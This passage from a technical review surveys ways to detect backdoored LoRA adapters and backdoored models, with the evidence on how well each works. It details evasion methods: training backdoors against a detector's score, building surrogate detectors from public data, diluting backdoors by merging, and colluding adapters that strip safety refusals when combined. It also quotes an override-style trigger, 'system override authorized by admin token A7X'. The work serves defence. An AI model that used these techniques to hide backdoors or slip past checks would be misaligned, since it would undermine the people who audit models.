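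Z-PEFT and WSD may be easier to copy accurately than PEFTGuard. A copy of PEFTGuard can differ from the original because its training starts from random weights. Z-PEFT's regression penalizes large coefficients, so there is exactly one best fit for a given dataset and group of settings. Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on the public PADBench dataset and list the settings they searched. An attacker who used the same adapters and settings should get practically the same detector, and could use it to test any adapter before publishing it. WSD would be about as easy to copy for anyone who had its calibration adapters. A defender who deploys either detector would be safer training it on a private collection of adapters.

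In another respect the spectral detectors may be harder to fool. If E is the change that an attacker makes to an update, then no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of E:

|σᵢ(ΔW + E) − σᵢ(ΔW)| ≤ σ₁(E)

PEFTGuard's network has no comparable guarantee, so tiny changes to many entries might add up to a large change in its score. But the spectral guarantee is weaker than it looks. If E adds 0.001 to every entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, E's largest singular value is about 4.1. If the signs are random, it is only about 0.13. So, as with PEFTGuard, many small changes can have a large effect if they are coordinated, but have little effect otherwise. Only an experiment could show whether changes that restore a normal spectrum also destroy the backdoor.

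Such an experiment would probably find large differences between adapters. One backdoored adapter of rank 1,024 examined by Pitzalis and colleagues had a Z-PEFT score of 16.26, far above the decision boundary at 0, while the QLoRA adapter that passed without being altered was already just below it. Z-PEFT also draws on many features. The most influential tenth of its feature groups accounts for about 55% of the total influence on its scores, and the rest comes from a large number of weak signals. This would hinder someone adjusting features by hand, but it is much less of an obstacle to an optimiser, which changes all the weights at once and worked against PEFTGuard despite its billion inputs.

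Poisoned adapters come much closer to passing the norm statistic from Lelle, which measures how unevenly training changes the matrices. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, all 30 poisoned adapters that it caught would have passed if their values had been 6% lower, and the closest would have passed with a 1% reduction. Lelle assumes an attacker who can modify the loss function, as such a reduction would require, but the study's poisoned adapters come from ordinary training on poisoned data. No published study appears to test a weight-only detector against adapters trained from the start to pass it.

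## Whole models trained against their detectors

Researchers have tested whole models trained against their detectors, though most of these models were small image classifiers and most of the studies appeared before 2025. The attacker in these studies runs every step of the training, as does someone who publishes an adapter. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call this full control. The studies are only indirect evidence about adapters, but unlike the adapter studies, they cover what happens when the attacker responds to a detector and the defender responds in turn.

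### A detector that learns from other models

Much of this work concerns Meta Neural Trojan Detection, or MNTD ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). Xu, Wang and colleagues designed it in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) for defenders who can run a suspect model but can't inspect its weights. Like PEFTGuard, MNTD learns from labelled examples of clean and backdoored networks, but it is a behavioural test because it uses their outputs instead of their weights.

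Xu and colleagues first train 4,096 "shadow" models on the same task as the suspect model, half of them clean and half backdoored. They need only 2% of the original training data for this. For each backdoored model, they randomly choose the trigger's shape, position and pattern, and the answer the trigger should produce, so that the detector doesn't specialise in one attack. They then give every shadow model the same ten inputs and join its outputs into one list. For a task with ten image classes, the list has 100 numbers. A small neural network, the meta-classifier, learns to classify models as clean or backdoored from these lists.

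The ten inputs start as random noise. Every step from an input to the meta-classifier's output is differentiable, so Xu and colleagues can calculate how a small change in an input would affect the meta-classifier's error. They use these calculations to adjust the inputs and the meta-classifier together until clean and backdoored models respond to the inputs as differently as possible.

MNTD had an average AUROC of 0.97 over nine combinations of task and attack. Its AUROC was at least 0.89 on each of five trigger shapes that were missing from its training collection. For a digit-recognition task, preparing MNTD took about 14 hours, and testing a suspect model took less than three milliseconds.

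### The attacker's reply

Differentiability also helps an attacker who has the meta-classifier and its ten inputs, because they can add the detector's score to the training loss. Xu and colleagues tried this against their own detector, and the backdoored models always passed, with a negligible loss of ordinary accuracy and attack success.

That result is much better for the attacker than the one in Sun and colleagues' test of PEFTGuard, where many of the backdoors stopped working. The comparison is loose because the detectors and models differ, but it supports the suspicion that the PEFTGuard experiment overstates how much evading detection weakens a backdoor.

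Xu and colleagues responded with a randomised version of MNTD. The defender sets the meta-classifier's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and tunes only the ten inputs. This works because, for almost any fixed meta-classifier, the inputs can be tuned until backdoored models score higher than clean ones. The defender can draw new weights for each batch of suspect models and reuse the shadow models, which take up nearly all of the preparation time.

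In the test of this version, the attacker knew everything except the defender's draw. They made their own draw, trained backdoored models to pass the resulting detector, and submitted them to the defender's detector. The table gives AUROCs. A patch trigger replaces part of the input, and a blended trigger faintly covers the whole input.

| Task and trigger | Original MNTD, ordinary attack | Randomised MNTD, ordinary attack | Randomised MNTD, adaptive attack |
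|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.885 |
| Digits, blended | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.819 |
| Photographs, patch | 0.920 | 0.970 | 0.948 |
| Photographs, blended | 0.955 | 0.844 | 0.756 |
| Spoken commands, patch | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.889 |
| Spoken commands, blended | 0.998 | 0.919 | 0.905 |
| Electricity use, patch | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Electricity use, blended | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
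| Film reviews, inserted words | 0.892 | 0.968 | 0.948 |
| Average | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.890 |

Xu and colleagues say that evasion made the models easier to detect in some cases. This is true for two tasks (photographs with a patch, and film reviews), and only when the results are compared with those of the original MNTD. When the randomised detector was used both with and without the adaptive attack, the attack lowered the AUROC on all nine tasks.

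A detector with an average AUROC of 0.89 is far better than one that every adaptive attacker evades, but it would be a weak filter for a repository. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, and the defender sets the threshold to flag 1% of clean models, an AUROC of 0.962 means catching about 57% of backdoored models, and 0.89 means catching about 28%. The attacker in this test also prepared against only one random draw. Preparing against many might have worked better, so the AUROC against a determined attacker could be lower.

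### Failures without an adversary

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, reran MNTD and two other well-known detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, using the published code. They tested only simple backdoors within each detector's claimed scope and varied conditions such as the architecture and the length of training. They found two failures for each detector.

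For each answer a model can give, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to the inputs that produces that answer everywhere. A backdoor creates a shortcut, so the attacker's answer should need an unusually small change. The method takes the distance between the smallest of these changes and their median, divides it by the typical distance from the median and by a constant, 1.4826, and flags the model if the result exceeds 2. With only two possible answers, the median lies halfway between the two changes, so both distances equal half the gap and the result is always 1 ÷ 1.4826, or 0.67. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every model with two answers, backdoored or not. Many adapters discussed here sort film reviews or recognise malicious prompts, and both tasks have two answers.

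Neural Cleanse also did badly on large image classifiers. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of eight combinations of architecture and dataset. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly for one combination, passed both as clean for five, and flagged both as backdoored for two.

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) changes the activity of one neuron at a time and looks for any that push the model towards a particular answer. It can detect a backdoor when half of the training data is poisoned, but with 11% poisoned it missed backdoors that worked over 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suggest that poisoning less of the data spreads the backdoor over many neurons, none of which stands out. In a further test, they kept the backdoored model's weights close to those of a clean one, and ABS gave the two models nearly identical scores. They chose this method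 because it breaks the assumption behind ABS, but they don't count it as an adaptive attack. The poisoned adapters in the WSD and PEFTGuard collections were trained on data with at most 5% poison, so an adapter detector that looked for single dominant neurons would probably struggle too.

MNTD's published code sets the detection threshold at the median score of the test models, which a defender with one suspect model can't know. When Qiu and colleagues used the median of the training models instead, accuracy dropped to between 50% and 53%. In one case, the training median was −4.69 and the test median was 15.70. Nearly every test model scored above the threshold, so the detector flagged clean and backdoored models alike.

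The scores had shifted because MNTD gives higher scores to better-trained models. Its shadow models for the photograph task were 39% accurate, while the test models reached 61%. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean test models for eight passes through the data instead of four, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.50. It was 0.43 on 40 fully trained networks of a larger design, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few models. It fell to 0.13 when the clean networks had twice as much training as the backdoored ones.

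Training only the clean models for longer is a harsh test, because it adds a difference between the classes that is unrelated to backdoors. But honest publishers do train for different lengths of time, and an attacker can choose any length. Differences in training length could also confuse weight-only detectors, because further training changes an adapter's weights whether or not it has a backdoor. A defender can guard against this by varying the training length of both the benign and the backdoored adapters used to train the detector.

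### Retraining on evasive models

The obvious response to an evasive model is to add it to the detector's training collection. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues organised a 2022 competition that tested this response and a more thorough one, and described it in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023).

In one track, each team acted as the attacker and trained 200 backdoored digit classifiers with prescribed triggers that had to work more than 97% of the time. For each submission, the organisers' server trained a new copy of MNTD on some of the backdoored networks, along with clean ones, and tested it on the rest. MNTD was therefore trained on labelled examples of the same attack it was tested on. It still did no better than chance on the winning teams' networks, whereas the best of the organisers' three detectors had an AUROC of 0.941 on ordinary backdoors.

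MNTD probably failed to separate the evasive networks from clean ones because both responded to its inputs in much the same way. If two groups have the same distribution on the features a detector uses, no amount of labelled data will let it tell them apart. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the reason, since five-fold cross-validation gave MNTD 160 evasive networks to learn from in each run, and Xu and colleagues got good results on ordinary backdoors with 128.

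The other two detectors used a network's accuracy and how specifically it responds to its own trigger. The scoring rules rewarded entrants for pushing the detectors' AUROCs below 0.5, where a defender could reverse the scores, as with PEFTGuard on AdaLoRA adapters. The leading team's figure of 0.493 therefore overstates how well its networks were hidden. Mazeika and colleagues say the winning methods still beat the organisers' own evasive backdoors after allowing for this.

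In the final round, the organisers used the method of NJUST, one of the top three teams, to produce 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them backdoored, and invited entrants to find the backdoors with any detector they liked. This round opened nine days after the first had closed, according to the competition's web page, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022). The table gives the AUROCs for this round and for an earlier track in which the organisers had made the backdoors moderately hard to detect.

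| Networks | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier detection track | 0.737 | 0.634 | 0.629 | 0.9998 |
| Final round | 0.603 | 0.498 | 0.490 | 1.000 |

Two teams scored a perfect 1.000 on networks on which MNTD and ABS had done no better than guessing. One, IUB, fed the networks' weights directly into a classifier designed for time series. Exness, which won the earlier track, computed simple summary statistics for each layer's weights and fitted simple regressions to them, which is close to what WSD does with adapters. Mazeika and colleagues infer that it may be hard to insert a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights.

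This is the most encouraging result for weight-only detection in the older literature, but the order of the rounds favoured the defenders. The evasive track had scored networks only on their behaviour, so entrants had no reason to disguise the weights. The detectors that won the final round examined those weights, and the competition ended before any team could train new networks against them. The final round's AUROC of 1.000 therefore has the same limitation as WSD's perfect score.

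Later work does not settle what happens when attackers and weight-based detectors keep adapting to each other. *Game of Trojans* (2024) treats the contest as a repeated game and concludes that an attacker who knows the detector can bypass it if it uses only the model's outputs. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) compared 12 attacks and 17 defences and found that defences working on the weights easily countered existing stealthy backdoors, which researchers had barely tested against such defences.

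### What secrecy, randomness and retraining buy

The two versions of MNTD give a rough measure of how much secrecy helps the defender. An attacker who had the whole detector always passed, while one who lacked only the randomly drawn numbers faced an average AUROC of 0.89. The method was public in both cases, so the protection came from the attacker being unable to look up or reconstruct those numbers.

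An adapter detector loses most of that protection once its training collection is public, because attackers can then build a surrogate detector. If the trained detector and its threshold are also public, attackers can check whether the surrogate agrees with the original.

Attackers can still learn about a secret detector from its verdicts. If a repository immediately tells every uploader whether a file has passed, and 3% of an attacker's attempts would pass, the attacker needs about 33 uploads on average to get one through. Limiting the number of verdicts per account slows this down. Rescanning old files with a new detector may catch a backdoored file that passed earlier, but it can't help people who have already downloaded it.

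Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the detector works. One solution is to publish the method and keep the test models private. The US intelligence research agency IARPA did this in TrojAI, a backdoor detection programme it launched in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme scored detectors on private models and posted the results on a public leaderboard.

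Randomisation is most useful when a defender combines several draws. As an invented example, suppose that an evasive adapter has a 70% chance of passing any one draw, that a benign adapter has a 1% chance of being a false alarm, and that the draws are independent. With ten draws, the defender could use either of these rules:

| Rule | Evasive adapters caught | Benign adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
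| One draw only | 30% | 1% |
| Flag if any of ten draws objects | 97% | 9.6% |
| Flag if at least two of ten object | 85% | 0.4% |

The last rule is better than a single draw in both columns. But real draws won't be independent, and if they all depend on the same few features, an adapter that passes one will tend to pass the rest. Spectral detectors train quickly, so a defender could easily redraw them, choosing the training adapters, layers or features at random each time. It is an open question whether the resulting detectors would differ enough in their results on evasive adapters to be useful.

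Retraining can't help a detector catch changes that its features don't capture, such as rotations of an adapter's input directions in the case of Z-PEFT. Retraining also requires labelled examples, and the evasive adapters that matter most are already in the repository because the detector classified them as benign. In practice, the defender would have to generate examples by attacking their own detector and hope that real attackers use similar methods.

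### From image classifiers to adapters

Even a small adapter can give an attacker more weights in which to hide a backdoor than the competition's networks did. The 8,000 networks took up just over 60 gigabytes, or about 7.5 megabytes each, enough for roughly 1.9 million weights at four bytes per weight. A rank-8 adapter that changes the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B has 4.2 million. However, the adapter's low rank restricts how its weights can change the model, and nobody knows how much that hinders evasion.

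The competition was also easier for defenders because all the clean networks in its final round had learned to recognise digits, so anything unusual in the weights was likely to be the backdoor. Adapters in a public repository differ in task, language and training method, which makes a backdoor harder to spot. The competition's networks also differ from language models in architecture. Mazeika and colleagues credit Exness's summary statistics with strong results on three of the four datasets in the detection track. The fourth used vision transformers, the competition's closest networks to a language model.

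TrojAI's rounds progressed from image classifiers in 2020 to large language models in 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis worked best on small models with a reference set for comparison, and became much less effective on large ones, where the traces of a backdoor were statistically insignificant. They say methods that reconstruct the trigger were arguably the most successful.

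Adapters avoid part of this problem because an adapter file contains only the change from a known base model, while in a whole model the traces of a backdoor are mixed with everything else the model has learned. That may be why PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT still worked on a model with 13 billion weights. But Lelle's norm statistic lost most of its signal on a larger model even though it used only the adapter, so isolating the change doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will stand out.

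## Merging a backdoored adapter with benign ones

Merging a backdoored adapter with a benign one may require no knowledge of the detector, unlike training against it, because the merged adapter may look more normal on whatever the detector measures. People also merge adapters for honest reasons, such as combining coding and math skills, so a repository can't simply refuse merged files.

### A merged file and a set of files

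Let Δ1 be a backdoored adapter's update to one weight matrix and Δ2 a benign adapter's update to the same matrix. A weighted merge is

ΔW = aΔ1 + (1 − a)Δ2

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the backdoored part. The merged update has at most the combined rank of the two, so two adapters of rank 8 fit exactly into one of rank 16. The attacker publishes this as a single file, and a weight-only detector that checks it is checking the same update that the user will run.

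Users can also download several adapters and load them together. The model then computes W₀x + Δ1x + Δ2x, usually with each adapter at full strength. The backdoored file is unchanged, so a detector is as likely to catch it as before. The repository has checked each file separately, but possibly nobody has checked the sum.

"Merging" can also mean adding an adapter to the base model's own weights. Lelle notes that users often do this with downloaded adapters and deploy the result after at most a quick check. Anyone with the original base model can recover the update by subtracting the base weights from the merged weights, but if the user added several adapters, this gives only their sum.

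### What dilution does to the detector and the backdoor

A result called Weyl's inequality limits how far the backdoored part can move each singular value:

|σᵢ(aΔ1 + (1 − a)Δ2) − (1 − a)σᵢ(Δ2)| ≤ aσ₁(Δ1)

If a is 0.25 and the backdoored update's largest singular value is 4, each singular value of the merged update differs by at most 1 from the corresponding singular value of the benign update scaled by 0.75. This scaling lowers the benign update's norm but doesn't change its concentration or entropy, which don't depend on overall size.

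The following example uses invented spectra and assumes that the two updates share no directions.

| Update | Spectrum | Norm | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 4.36 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| Benign | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Merged, a = 0.25 | 2.25 four times, 1, then 0.25 three times | 4.63 | 0.21 | 1.79 |

The merged update is less concentrated than the benign one. Even if all the directions of the two updates coincided, its concentration would be only 0.30. A detector might use the tail of weak directions to detect merging, but merges of benign adapters can have such a tail too.

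Merging also weakens the backdoor. Suppose a triggered input makes the original backdoored update change a matrix's output by 40. After the merge, the backdoored part contributes only 10. The backdoor still works if it needs a change of 8, but fails if it needs 20. The benign part may also push the model towards the correct answer, so that the backdoor needs a larger change to work. A backdoor that relies on several layers in sequence may lose more than three quarters of its effect, since each layer's contribution is weaker.

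The next table extends the example to other weights. It assumes that the backdoor shifts a detector's statistic by four standard deviations before merging, that this shift falls in proportion to a, and that benign merges vary as much as ordinary benign adapters.

| Weight of backdoored part | AUROC | Change in output | Backdoor works if it needs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 20 | Yes |
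| 0.25 | 0.76 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 4 | No |

The detector steadily loses accuracy as the backdoored adapter's merge weight falls, but the backdoor keeps working until its strength drops below the minimum it needs. The danger therefore depends on how far the strength of real backdoors exceeds that minimum before merging.

### Backdoors that survived merging

*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) tested a backdoor that makes Llama-2-7B mention Amazon when answering questions about OpenAI. In a mathematics adapter, the backdoor worked on 92.5% of questions before merging with a clean coding adapter and on 80% afterwards. In a coding adapter merged with a clean mathematics one, the rate fell from 85% to 55%. All the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 test questions. If so, the first drop is from 37 answers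 to 32 and could be chance, but the second, from 34 to 22, is less likely to be.

They also tested a backdoor that makes answers about Joe Biden more negative, scoring each answer's positivity from 0 to 100. In the mathematics adapter, the backdoor lowered the score by 44 points before merging and 33 after. In the coding adapter, the drop shrank from 43 points to 18 after merging.

These results don't measure dilution, however, because Liu and colleagues add the adapters' thin matrices instead of averaging their updates:

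(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The merged adapter contains both original updates at full strength, plus two cross terms that neither adapter had. So interference from the clean adapter or the cross terms must have weakened the backdoors. A backdoor scaled down to a quarter of its strength might be much less effective.

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the later version of this work, covers more tasks and newer models. Its backdoors bypass safety training, or make the model give negative answers or refuse to answer. The table shows the lowest and highest averages across five ways of merging. All figures are percentages.

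| Model and task | Task score before merging | Task score after merging | Attack success after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 87.5 | 80.9 to 85.9 | 55.3 to 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 43.7 | 18.6 to 34.9 | 96.4 to 99.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 65.0 | 60.2 to 63.0 | 84.2 to 98.9 |
| Mistral 7B, common sense | 86.2 | 75.2 to 85.8 | 59.6 to 83.0 |
| Mistral 7B, programming | 34.3 | 3.0 to 30.1 | 96.3 to 99.6 |
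| Mistral 7B, medicine | 60.0 | 21.6 to 58.4 | 91.6 to 99.4 |

Backdoors can survive merging, often almost intact, but they don't always. In one of the less favourable combinations, a backdoor for negative answers worked only 0.6% of the time. Some of the merging methods were designed to preserve the backdoor, so the averages better reflect what a deliberate attacker could achieve than what to expect when a user happens to merge a bad adapter with a good one.

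In these experiments, the merged adapters often lost more performance on the ordinary task than on the backdoor. On the common-sense tasks, Llama with a merged adapter still scored well above the 70.4% it scores without an adapter. But on programming, even the best merge lost about nine percentage points on Llama and four on Mistral, and some merges were nearly useless. The comparison doesn't include merges of two benign adapters, so we can't tell how much of this loss comes from the backdoor rather than from merging itself.

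Liu and colleagues' earlier experiments also suggest that detectors should examine the MLP updates. When they removed these updates from the backdoored mathematics adapter, the share of answers mentioning Amazon fell from 92.5% to 35%, with no loss of mathematical ability. Removing any one kind of attention update left the share at 75% or higher. This agrees with Lelle's results on the MLP. PEFTGuard, WSD and Z-PEFT don't examine the MLP, although 558 of the 796 LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B that Liu and colleagues counted on Hugging Face in May 2025 modified it as well as all four attention matrices.

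### Mixing followed by clean training

An experiment by Sun and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. They tried to remove the backdoor from a film-review adapter for Llama-2-7B, using 2,500 clean reviews for each of the two answers. The most successful method was fine-mixing, which combines the backdoored model's weights with the original pretrained weights and then trains the result on clean data.

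| Treatment | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| Clean training alone | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| Fine-mixing (mixing and clean training) | 7.2% | 96.1% |
| Preference training | 0% | 64.6% |

Fine-mixing removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect, since the 7.2% left afterward is close to the 4.6% for a model without a backdoor. If the mixing is a weighted average, it turns W₀ + ΔW into W₀ + aΔW, which is the same as merging the adapter with an empty one.

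But mixing accounts for little of the reduction. Clean training alone lowered the attack success rate by 90.2 percentage points, and adding mixing lowered it by another 2.6. With 1,000 triggered reviews, chance could easily produce a difference almost that large. Mixing had a clearer effect on clean accuracy, which was 2.2 points higher than with clean training alone. Sun and colleagues didn't test mixing without training, so their experiment doesn't show whether dilution alone would have weakened the backdoor.

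The result is therefore compatible with *LoRATK*, where no clean training follows the merge. Merging a suspect adapter and then training on a few thousand trusted examples may remove most of a backdoor, at least on a task as simple as this one, but users can't count on merging alone to do so.

Merging with an adapter built for defence also had a limited effect. Liu and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the trigger, and trained a defensive adapter on harmless answers to prompts containing it. Merging this with the backdoored mathematics adapter reduced the Amazon answers from 92.5% to 75%, barely lower than the 80% from merging with an ordinary coding adapter. Doubling the training data weakened the backdoor considerably but didn't eliminate it.

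### Harm that appears only in combination

Adapters that a detector correctly classifies as safe one at a time can still be harmful when a user loads them together. Suppose a model starts to give harmful answers if one matrix's output moves by more than 8 in a certain direction. Two adapters that each move it by 5 in that direction are harmless alone, but together they move it by 10 and the model gives harmful answers.

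In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) showed that adapters can each leave a model's refusals largely intact but make it comply with most harmful requests when combined. Combining the adapters is enough to cause this behaviour, without a trigger in the prompt, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used so far.

Ding ran PEFTGuard on the individual adapters, and it classified them all as benign. This is weak evidence of a flaw in PEFTGuard, since each adapter was harmless by itself. The detector had also not been trained on adapters of this kind, and Ding reports no control test on ordinary backdoored adapters, so PEFTGuard may have been labeling every adapter benign. A second measure compares an update with the direction that separates safety-trained models from those without safety training. On this measure, the colluding adapters mostly fell between a benign adapter and a harmful one, but those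 two were too close together for the measure to be much use.

A repository can't solve the problem by checking every combination. As Ding points out, the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of files. With 10,000 adapters there are about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. At one second per check, the pairs would take 19 months and the groups of three about 5,300 years.

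However, each user loads only one of these combinations at a time. With one extra check, the software that loads the adapters could run a detector on the sum of their updates, weighted as the user has chosen. A repository could also prioritize checking sets of adapters that a publisher recommends using together.

It is unknown whether current detectors would classify such a sum correctly. PEFTGuard, WSD and Z-PEFT appear to have no published results on merged adapters. Their test collections consist of individually trained adapters, and Ding doesn't report how PEFTGuard classifies the combined update. Chen, Sun and colleagues report that a backdoor attack based on merging is more resistant to existing defences, which makes testing detectors on merged adapters more urgent.

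The test would take little compute because merging requires no training. From 250 benign and 250 backdoored adapters for the same base model, a defender could make 62,500 merged pairs at each merging weight, although pairs that share an adapter wouldn't be independent. Merges of two benign adapters would show how many benign files the detector flags. The defender would also have to run each backdoored merge with its trigger, because some backdoors will stop working at low merging weights.

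## Tests that run the adapter

An attacker can disguise an adapter's weights, but a backdoor still has to change the model's answer when the trigger appears. A defender who knew the trigger could run the adapter on the same prompt with and without the trigger and see the difference, however ordinary the weights looked. Behavioural tests may therefore have an advantage over weight-only detectors, but defenders don't normally know the trigger.

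Running the model isn't enough by itself to detect a backdoor. An attacker who had a copy of MNTD always evaded it, because the backdoor didn't need to act on any of MNTD's ten test inputs. Running the model helps only on inputs that trigger the backdoor. A defender can try to guess such an input, or monitor the adapter in use and wait for an attacker to supply one.

### Guessing a phrase close to the trigger

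Lelle developed a guessing test for the adapters that label prompts as malicious or benign. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which imitates a citation of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The test puts each of about twenty candidate phrases in front of each malicious prompt. For a phrase p, let r_p be the share of these prompts that the adapter then labels benign. The test computes two numbers:

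outlier gap = largest r_p − average r_p

mean attack rate = average r_p

For one adapter with 25 poisoned training examples, the most effective phrase worked on every prompt and the average success rate across phrases was 0.30, so the gap between the two was 0.70. A clean adapter had a gap of 0.02. The gap is large when one phrase works much better than the rest, while the mean also rises when many phrases work a little.

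The backdoor generalises, so phrases other than the trigger can also activate it. With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations activated it on 96% of prompts, but similar citations of other standards did so on only 17%. A defender therefore didn't need the exact trigger, only some phrase with "RFC" and a number. The table shows results for 30 poisoned and 4 clean adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with each threshold set at the highest value among the clean adapters.

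| Phrases tried | Caught by outlier gap | Caught by mean attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, 5 other RFC citations, 15 others | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 5 other RFC citations, 15 others | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15 others only | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The AUROC was 1 in the first two rows. In the third, it was 0.91 for the gap and 0.93 for the mean. All the missed adapters had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, few enough that the trigger was unreliable. Lelle lists six adapters that the test missed without RFC phrases. The gap missed five and the mean missed four, so three must have passed both. Flagging an adapter on either number would have caught 27 of the 30.

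The test also passed the adapter trained on five poisoned examples, which had a gap of 0.016, against 0.015 for a clean adapter. The norm statistic had flagged this adapter even though its backdoor failed. Probing therefore seems to measure the backdoor itself rather than a side effect of the poisoned data.

### Thresholds that carry over

Lelle applied the same thresholds to two other base models, using RFC phrases but not the trigger. On Qwen 2.5 7B, where the weight statistics had lost most of their signal, one clean adapter had a gap of 0.016 and six poisoned ones had gaps from 0.38 to 0.85. On Llama 3.2 1B, one clean adapter had a gap of 0.012 and three poisoned ones had gaps from 0.17 to 0.60. The test classified all eleven adapters correctly.

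A behavioural threshold should carry over to other models better than a weight threshold, because the gap is a share of changed answers, which means the same thing on any model, while the size of an update depends on the model's dimensions, the rank and the random seed. But there is very little evidence on false alarms. A detector that flags 78% of clean adapters would still clear both of these clean adapters about 5% of the time.

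The threshold for the gap is also very low, at 0.025. The test set contains 60 malicious prompts, so a phrase that changes one answer produces a gap of about 0.016, and a phrase that changes two produces about 0.03 if the other phrases change almost no answers. Two mislabelled prompts can therefore be enough to flag a clean adapter. This happened in a later experiment, where a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, although Lelle doesn't discuss it as a false alarm.

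That experiment used more than twice as many phrases, which gave the clean adapter more chances to make two mistakes on the same phrase. Suppose each phrase has an independent 0.3% chance of changing each answer, which is about that adapter's average. The chance that at least one phrase changes two or more answers is then 25% with 20 phrases and 47% with 44. A defender who adds phrases to cover more triggers should therefore recalibrate the threshold on clean adapters. But a higher threshold misses more poisoned adapters. At 0.10, the gap caught only about 80% of them, even with RFC phrases in the set.

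### Triggers far from the probes

An attacker can choose a trigger that the defender is unlikely to test anything close to. Lelle trained three more adapters with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X". It worked on 79% of prompts on average, versus 100% for the RFC trigger at the same level of poisoning. Small changes to the wording often worked too, but unrelated phrases had almost no effect. When Lelle removed every phrase resembling the new trigger, the gap no longer distinguished the poisoned adapters (0.019, 0.025 and 0.031) from the clean one (0.029). The mean attack rate clearly flagged two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was right at the threshold.

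Lelle didn't design this trigger to evade the test, so an attacker who knew the list of phrases could probably evade it better. They could also train the adapter to respond only to the exact trigger and not to similar phrases. Lelle notes that an attacker could choose a trigger that the probes don't cover, but did not test an attacker who trains against the detector.

The defender can't easily predict which phrases are close enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor, either. On Llama, the backdoor responded mainly to the first word of the RFC trigger, "per". The meaningless phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which starts with the same letters, worked on 85% to 90% of prompts in the two adapters with the strongest backdoors. On Qwen 1.5B, with the same training data, nonsense phrases worked on about 3%.

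Testing every possible trigger is feasible only for the simplest kinds. If the trigger is one of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), testing each in front of 60 prompts takes six million short answers, or about 17 hours at 100 answers a second. If the trigger is two tokens in a particular order, the same search takes about 190 years. Some triggers aren't phrases at all, such as the biblical writing style in PADBench.

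A guided search may do better. Lelle tried one that starts with 64 random phrases and edits the best of them one token at a time, keeping changes that move the model's scores towards "benign". These scores can move before the answer changes, so they can guide the search before any phrase works. The search perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. Lelle calls these the easiest cases because the backdoors were at full strength. But they had 15 poisoned examples, and by Lelle's earlier figures such backdoors work on only 31% of triggered prompts. Either the result is more impressive than Lelle suggests or one of the numbers is wrong. Six adapters are also too few to rule out luck.

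Probing also requires the defender to know what a harmful answer would be. For a security filter, it is a "benign" label on a malicious prompt, but a general assistant's hidden behaviour might be an advertisement or a faulty line of code, so the defender has no single answer to count.

### Waiting for the trigger

LoRAScan avoids the guessing problem by checking each prompt while the adapter is in use. It rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and 3.4% of clean ones. These are rates per prompt, so they aren't comparable with the share of adapters that a repository's detector catches.

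For each adapted matrix, let M be the largest magnitude of the output of A at any token in the prompt, and m the average over all its tokens. The score is

s = M × ln(1 + M/m)

If nine tokens have a magnitude of 1 and one has a magnitude of 6, the average is 1.5 and the score is 9.7. If all ten have a magnitude of 6, the score is 4.2. A high score therefore requires a large response concentrated on a few tokens, as one might expect from a short trigger.

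Obidov and colleagues calibrate LoRAScan for each adapter with 40 ordinary prompts. They standardise the scores and average them over the least variable 5% of the adapted matrices. LoRAScan rejects any prompt that scores far enough above the median before the model answers. Preparation takes about 12 seconds per adapter, and each prompt then takes about 30 milliseconds. Their tests included triggers with several parts that must all appear in a set order, which a defender would find very hard to guess.

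If clean scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold would reject about 0.1% of clean prompts, but the actual false alarm rate was over thirty times higher, and it reached 7.3% in the worst group of tests. Forty prompts are probably too few to show how high clean scores can go, and general instructions may not resemble the prompts that a specialised adapter receives. All 75 adapters in the main test were backdoored, so the results don't show how often LoRAScan would raise false alarms on an adapter without a backdoor.

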